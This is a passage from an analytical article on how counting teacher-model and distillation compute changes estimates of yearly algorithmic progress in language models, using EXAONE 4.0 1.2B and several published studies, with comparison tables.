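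The test results also leave it unclear whether the small EXAONE learned from a teacher. In its reasoning mode, it solved 45.2% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, against 36.8% for the larger Qwen3 1.7B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, it scored 71.5% and the Qwen model 73.9%. These scores could come from training on a stronger model's worked solutions, or from LG training the model heavily on mathematics without a teacher. A teacher probably contributed little during pretraining, because the model read 10,000 tokens for each of its parameters, and by Busbridge and colleagues' formulas a teacher has little left to add at that point.

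The compute used for any help from another model can still be bounded with the formula from *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, which adds up student training, teacher scoring and text generation. Answers written by the 32B sibling would add little to the total. To match the small model's pretraining compute, the sibling would have had to write about 1.35 trillion tokens, more than 300 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's answers.

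Scoring all 12 trillion pretraining tokens with the sibling would add 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the sibling's own pretraining adds 2.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives the yearly fall under each assumption, once from Llama 3.1 405B and once from GPT-4, which scored lower on the index than the small EXAONE. Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-4's compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its hardware and training time.

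| Compute charged to EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | Total (FLOP) | Yearly fall from Llama 3.1 405B (1 year) | Yearly fall from GPT-4 (2.3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own pretraining | 8.65 × 10²² | 500× | 10× |
| The same, plus the sibling scoring all its text | 8.5 × 10²³ | 48× | 3.9× |
| Its own pretraining, plus the sibling's | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15× | 2.4× |
| Both pretraining runs and the scoring | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 11× | 2.1× |
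| Its own pretraining, plus a teacher the size of R1 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 10× | 2.0× |

(The first rate is 500× instead of Scher's 210× because it uses only the two endpoints, while Scher fitted a line through all seven records.)

Only the first row is based on anything LG has reported. The others are assumed cases that give a range of possible rates, and a bigger teacher would lower the rate further. If the teacher took as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B, there would be no fall in compute.

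Counting its sibling's pretraining compute for EXAONE alone would not bring Scher's whole line down to 15×. EXAONE would no longer set a record and would drop off the line, because Qwen3-30B-A3B had passed the same level a few months earlier with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by Scher's estimate. Scher found that removing any single model leaves this line at about 50× or higher.

To get a lower rate, a researcher would have to add teacher compute to the other record-setters' totals as well. If Qwen2.5-72B had been the only teacher of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer model's total would be 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 4× less than Llama's. If every student's total included its teacher's compute, the 32B EXAONE might hold the record. It beat the smaller EXAONE on every test for which LG reports both, and if it had no teacher of its own, its 2.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP would mean that the compute needed fell 15× a year.

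Changing the rate for one score level has a limited effect on Scher's average. Replacing that level's 210× with 50× lowers the average from 57× to about 47× a year, and using 15× lowers it to about 40×. But the lines for scores of 15 and 20 also end in mid-July 2025, presumably with the same small model, so the recount would affect them too.

### What outsiders can know

LG was unusually open about compute, but an outsider still can't tell whether the small EXAONE had a teacher model. The European Open Source AI Index's *EXAONE* page lists no released pretraining or fine-tuning data for an updated version of the 32B model. A researcher who excludes distilled models has to guess whether to exclude the small EXAONE.

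The most capable models raise the same problem. The Rosetta Stone team lists o3 at 2.51, well above GPT-4.5 at 2.09, and both the team and Epoch AI, in its essay on software progress, think OpenAI may have distilled o3 in part from GPT-4.5. If so, the rate "without distilled models" includes a distilled model among its most important data points. o3 would also be far better than its teacher, which suggests that most of its advantage came from reinforcement learning.

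Synthetic data makes it even harder to decide which models to exclude. The team believes many recent models trained on some, but it doesn't know how much they used or how much should disqualify a model. Even developers who deliberately avoid teachers now train on web pages that include text from other people's models. Nobody records which pages those are, and their share has presumably grown since 2022.

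Companies that sell access to their models know more, but only about how those models are queried. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, it could count the queries but could not see which answers were used in training or what they contributed. The accused companies could see this, but they have little reason to publish it.

Even if the accusation is correct, how much it matters depends on the counting rule. Generating MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens with a model of R1's size would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of a final training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With a model ten times larger, it would take about 7%. A rule that counts only generation would barely change the total. A rule that counts the teacher's training would require a figure for Claude's training compute, which Anthropic hasn't published. Outside estimates for such models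 are poor. Epoch AI considers the compute figures it labels "Speculative" accurate only to within a factor of 30.

Scores are also incomplete. Artificial Analysis still shows estimates for some models it hasn't tested itself, including K-EXAONE, a later LG model. The Rosetta Stone paper tested whether developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. Measured capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading labs report than on ones they don't. At k = 0.168, that looks like a twofold saving in compute, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

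How a gap biases the result depends on the rule. The table assumes that help from earlier models has become more common over time.

| Gap in what outsiders know | Only models trained from scratch | Final run only | Teachers charged | Data as a separate input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recent model had an undisclosed teacher | Too fast, because the model stays in | Right for catch-up, too fast for frontier progress | Too fast, because the teacher's compute is missing | Too much credit to algorithms |
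| Recent web text includes models' writing | Too fast | Right for catch-up, too fast for frontier progress | Too fast | Too much credit to algorithms, unless the study measures text quality |
| Researchers wrongly assume a model had a teacher | Too slow, because an efficient model drops out | No effect | Too slow, because the total includes compute that didn't help | Too little credit to algorithms |
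| Researchers know the teacher but not its compute | No effect, because the student is out | No effect | Either way, depending on the guess | No effect |

Most of the errors make progress look too fast, and their size depends on how long the trend runs. If uncounted help cut the last model's compute fivefold and the first model had none, a line that spans *T* years overstates the yearly rate by a factor of 5^(1/*T*). That is about 11× for an eight-month line, 5× for one year, 1.9× for two and a half years, and 1.16× for the eleven years that Ho and colleagues covered. A different counting rule would therefore probably change the older, slower estimates little, unless it included the compute of very large teachers.

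Scher's trend lines that cover short periods are the most sensitive to the counting rule. The line for scores of 40 and above falls at a rate of 16.5× a year, but it covers less than eight months, so the fitted fall over the actual period is only about sixfold. A single student model with a good teacher could produce nearly all of that fall.

### Published rates side by side

Epoch AI has collected published estimates of software progress, its term for gains from better algorithms or data. The table adds three studies, two on images and one on pretraining data, and shows how each study handled help from other models. It converts halving times to yearly rates.

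| Study | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Models with teachers | Upstream compute counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None in the comparison | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers from 2012 on | 2.5× (1.4–8×) | Apparently kept | Probably checkpoints, not teachers |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, recipes and text of 2019–2025 | 1.6× | Not tested | None |
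| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining | 3× (1.5–64×) | Left out | Checkpoints in general |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Language models from 2023 on, mostly pretraining | 6× (1–50×) | Left out where known | None |
| The same, with distilled models | The same | 5× | Kept | None |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025, mostly pretraining | 16× median, 20× best guess (2–200×) | Kept | None |

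No row adds a teacher's compute, and Epoch AI notes in a footnote that this is the usual practice.

Ho and colleagues first published an interval equivalent to roughly 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Epoch AI later recalculated it with updated data, which made the interval much wider but left the central estimate at 3×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×. Whitfill has separately argued that a model like the one Ho used in earlier work could overstate the growth rate by up to nine times, because it assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any moment.

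Post-training doesn't fit well into any of these rows. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5× to 30× more compute would, and that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× on GPQA and MATH. These are one-off gains, not yearly rates. The only yearly figure is an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend. This gap matters here because Lambert describes teachers as being used mostly in post-training.

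Ho's guess of about 10× a year includes post-training compute and has an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It rests partly on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on the MMLU knowledge test. Ho estimates that this implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. If a larger OpenAI model had taught gpt-oss-20b and cut the compute it needed by a factor of five, the gain over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b would still be about 1.5× to 3.7× a year.

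The counting rule can therefore explain only part of the difference between 3× and 16×, which also reflects post-training and a later period. If using a teacher cut compute fivefold over the two and a half years to 2025, excluding that reduction would lower the measured rate of progress from 6× a year to about 3×. Counting all of the teacher's compute could remove the rest of the gain or show that efficiency fell, but calculating this requires compute figures that the developers of the best teachers haven't released.
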